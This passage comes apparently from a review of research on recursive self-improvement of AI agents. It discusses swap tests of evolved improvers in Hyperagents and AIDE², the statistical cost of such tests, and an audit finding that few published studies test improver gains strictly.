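*Hyperagents* then tests the evolved improvers on a task that played no part in their development, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver, which can't change during the test, makes k attempts to produce a better task agent, and validation scores decide which of the resulting agents is best. The measure, imp@k, is that agent's gain in test score over the starting task agent. The researchers set k to 50 and transferred the task agent, the improver, both or neither from the earlier runs.

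| Transferred from paper review and robotics | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The first and third rows form a swap test, because the original and evolved improvers both started from the original task agent and had the same number of attempts. The evolved improver did far better. In a similar test, improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gains, although their agents had done well on paper review and robotics. A loop can therefore produce good agents without producing an improver that works in a new domain.

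The evolved improvers had started recording the scores of successive versions and keeping notes on what had worked, which would be useful in almost any search. In one note, for example, an improver wrote that the most accurate paper reviewer was too harsh, and proposed combining its critical reasoning with the better balance of another version.

However, the test was unusually favourable to the evolved improver. The original improver was deliberately simple, with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so an improver could make a large gain by fixing that obvious fault. The test does not show how much the evolved improver would add to an agent that already worked.

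The advantage also shrank in longer runs. When the improvers could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that began with a transferred agent reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have given the loop a head start more than a higher final score.

One experiment did begin with a working agent, a grader built by people. A transferred improver raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 iterations, and its accuracy on the whole benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. But *Hyperagents* compares this result with the unmodified grader, not with what the original improver would have achieved from the same start. The result therefore shows that the loop could improve a good grader, but not that the evolved improver was responsible for the gain.

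### AIDE²'s trial of a discovered agent

In the main run of AIDE², Weco's human-built research agent served as the improver in the outer loop. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether a discovered agent, the one from step 47, would do this job better. They called this an ignition test. If discovered agents were better improvers than the agent that produced them, using them in that role could accelerate progress.

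Both improvers started by rewriting the same agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The discovered agent kept finding improvements, but its runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent's runs. The discovered agent may have been faster, since its runs reached their final level after about 20 steps on average, rather than about 40. Srikanth and colleagues consider the trial inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

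The trial may also have left little room for a difference to appear. The main run had continued from the same agent with the human-built improver and ended at 0.778, so all of these runs may have approached the limit of what this model and budget allow. The grades came from the same tasks that guided the search, so the trial doesn't show which improver's changes generalise better.

The results from HyperAgents and AIDE² are compatible. HyperAgents compared its evolved improver with a very simple one, starting from an agent that didn't work. AIDE² compared its discovered agent with the product of two years of engineering, starting from an already strong agent. AIDE² had also selected the discovered agent for its results on research tasks, not for its ability to improve other agents. The results suggest that a loop can turn a poor improver into a reasonable one, but they don't show that it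 can improve on a good one.

### Why the test is expensive

Each data point in a swap test is a whole improvement run, whereas in an ordinary benchmark it is one attempt at one task. Each step of an improvement run may require a new agent to work through many tasks.

Randomness enters at both levels. An agent's search for a solution to a task can go well or badly, so the grade that decides a promotion is noisy. The proposals also vary between runs, and one false promotion can send the rest of a run in a worse direction. Suppose there are n runs with each improver and m evaluations of each run's final agent. If σ_run is the typical variation between runs and σ_eval the typical error of one evaluation, the standard error of the difference between the two improvers is

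√(2(σ_run² + σ_eval²/m) / n).

Evaluating the final agents more times increases m, which reduces only the second term. Once that term is small, only adding complete runs can make the comparison much more precise.

For a conventional test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage Δ, each improver needs roughly 16σ²/Δ² runs, where σ² is the sum in the inner brackets. If the final grade has a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs and the true advantage is 0.005, each improver needs about 64 runs. These figures are invented, but Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between two agents' grades as within the noise. AIDE²'s main run took eight days for about 100 steps, so a run of 50 steps would take about four days, and 128 such runs would take more than 500 days one after another. With three runs per improver, as in the ignition test, the advantage would have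 to be about three times the standard deviation between runs to have the same chance of being detected.

Five runs per condition were enough in HyperAgents only because the difference was so large. The paper uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares matched pairs of results. With five pairs, the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.03 for a one-sided test and 0.06 for a two-sided one, even if the new improver does better in every pair.

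Running both improvers on the same set of starting agents, and comparing their results agent by agent, would remove some of the variation, since an agent that is hard to improve affects both. Cheaper or faster loops would also help. A SelfSearch run costs less than $7 before the final evaluation, while one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. But a result from a cheap or fast loop may not hold for a more expensive or slower one that works on harder problems.

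### How often published claims include the test

Few studies that claim a better improver report a strict swap test. For their audit, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv up to 17 October 2026 for papers whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 173, of which 114 ran and evaluated a self-improvement loop. Their census draws 90 studies from these 114 papers, and 26 of the 90 claim a better improver.

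A study meets the strict criterion only if it runs an earlier and a later improver with the same budget and from identical starting systems, not just systems with equal scores.

| Comparison reported | Studies claiming a better improver |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, no stated matched budget | 3 |
| A run with a changing improver and a run with a fixed one | 7 |
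| Another comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four studies make up 15% of the 26, with a 95% interval from 6% to 34%. A coder who had not seen the original classifications reassessed the comparisons and agreed on their type in 81% of cases. The search covers only papers that use the term, but a separate set of 20 well-known works shows the same pattern. Eight of the 20 claim a better improver, and only Zelikman and colleagues' STOP meets the criterion.

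*Hyperagents* is also in that set, but Chen and colleagues excluded its transfer experiment because the experiment moved the task agent and the improver together. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 addresses that objection by reporting the result of moving the improver alone, but it appeared after the audit's cut-off.

The four strict tests gave encouraging but uneven results. STOP's rewritten improver helped only with GPT-4. In MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of the starting system, and the updated improver added 7.2. In Sivia, a learned updater beat the initial one when both revised the same skill. MASS also reports a better improver, but it uses one model as agent, judge and optimiser, and its scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

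Published results probably make improvers look better than they are. Of the 23 comparisons of any kind, 22 favoured the proposed method and the other, in STOP, had a mixed result. Researchers who run a swap test and find no advantage have little reason to claim a better improver, so a count of claims can miss their results. AIDE², whose trial was inconclusive, is not among the 26.
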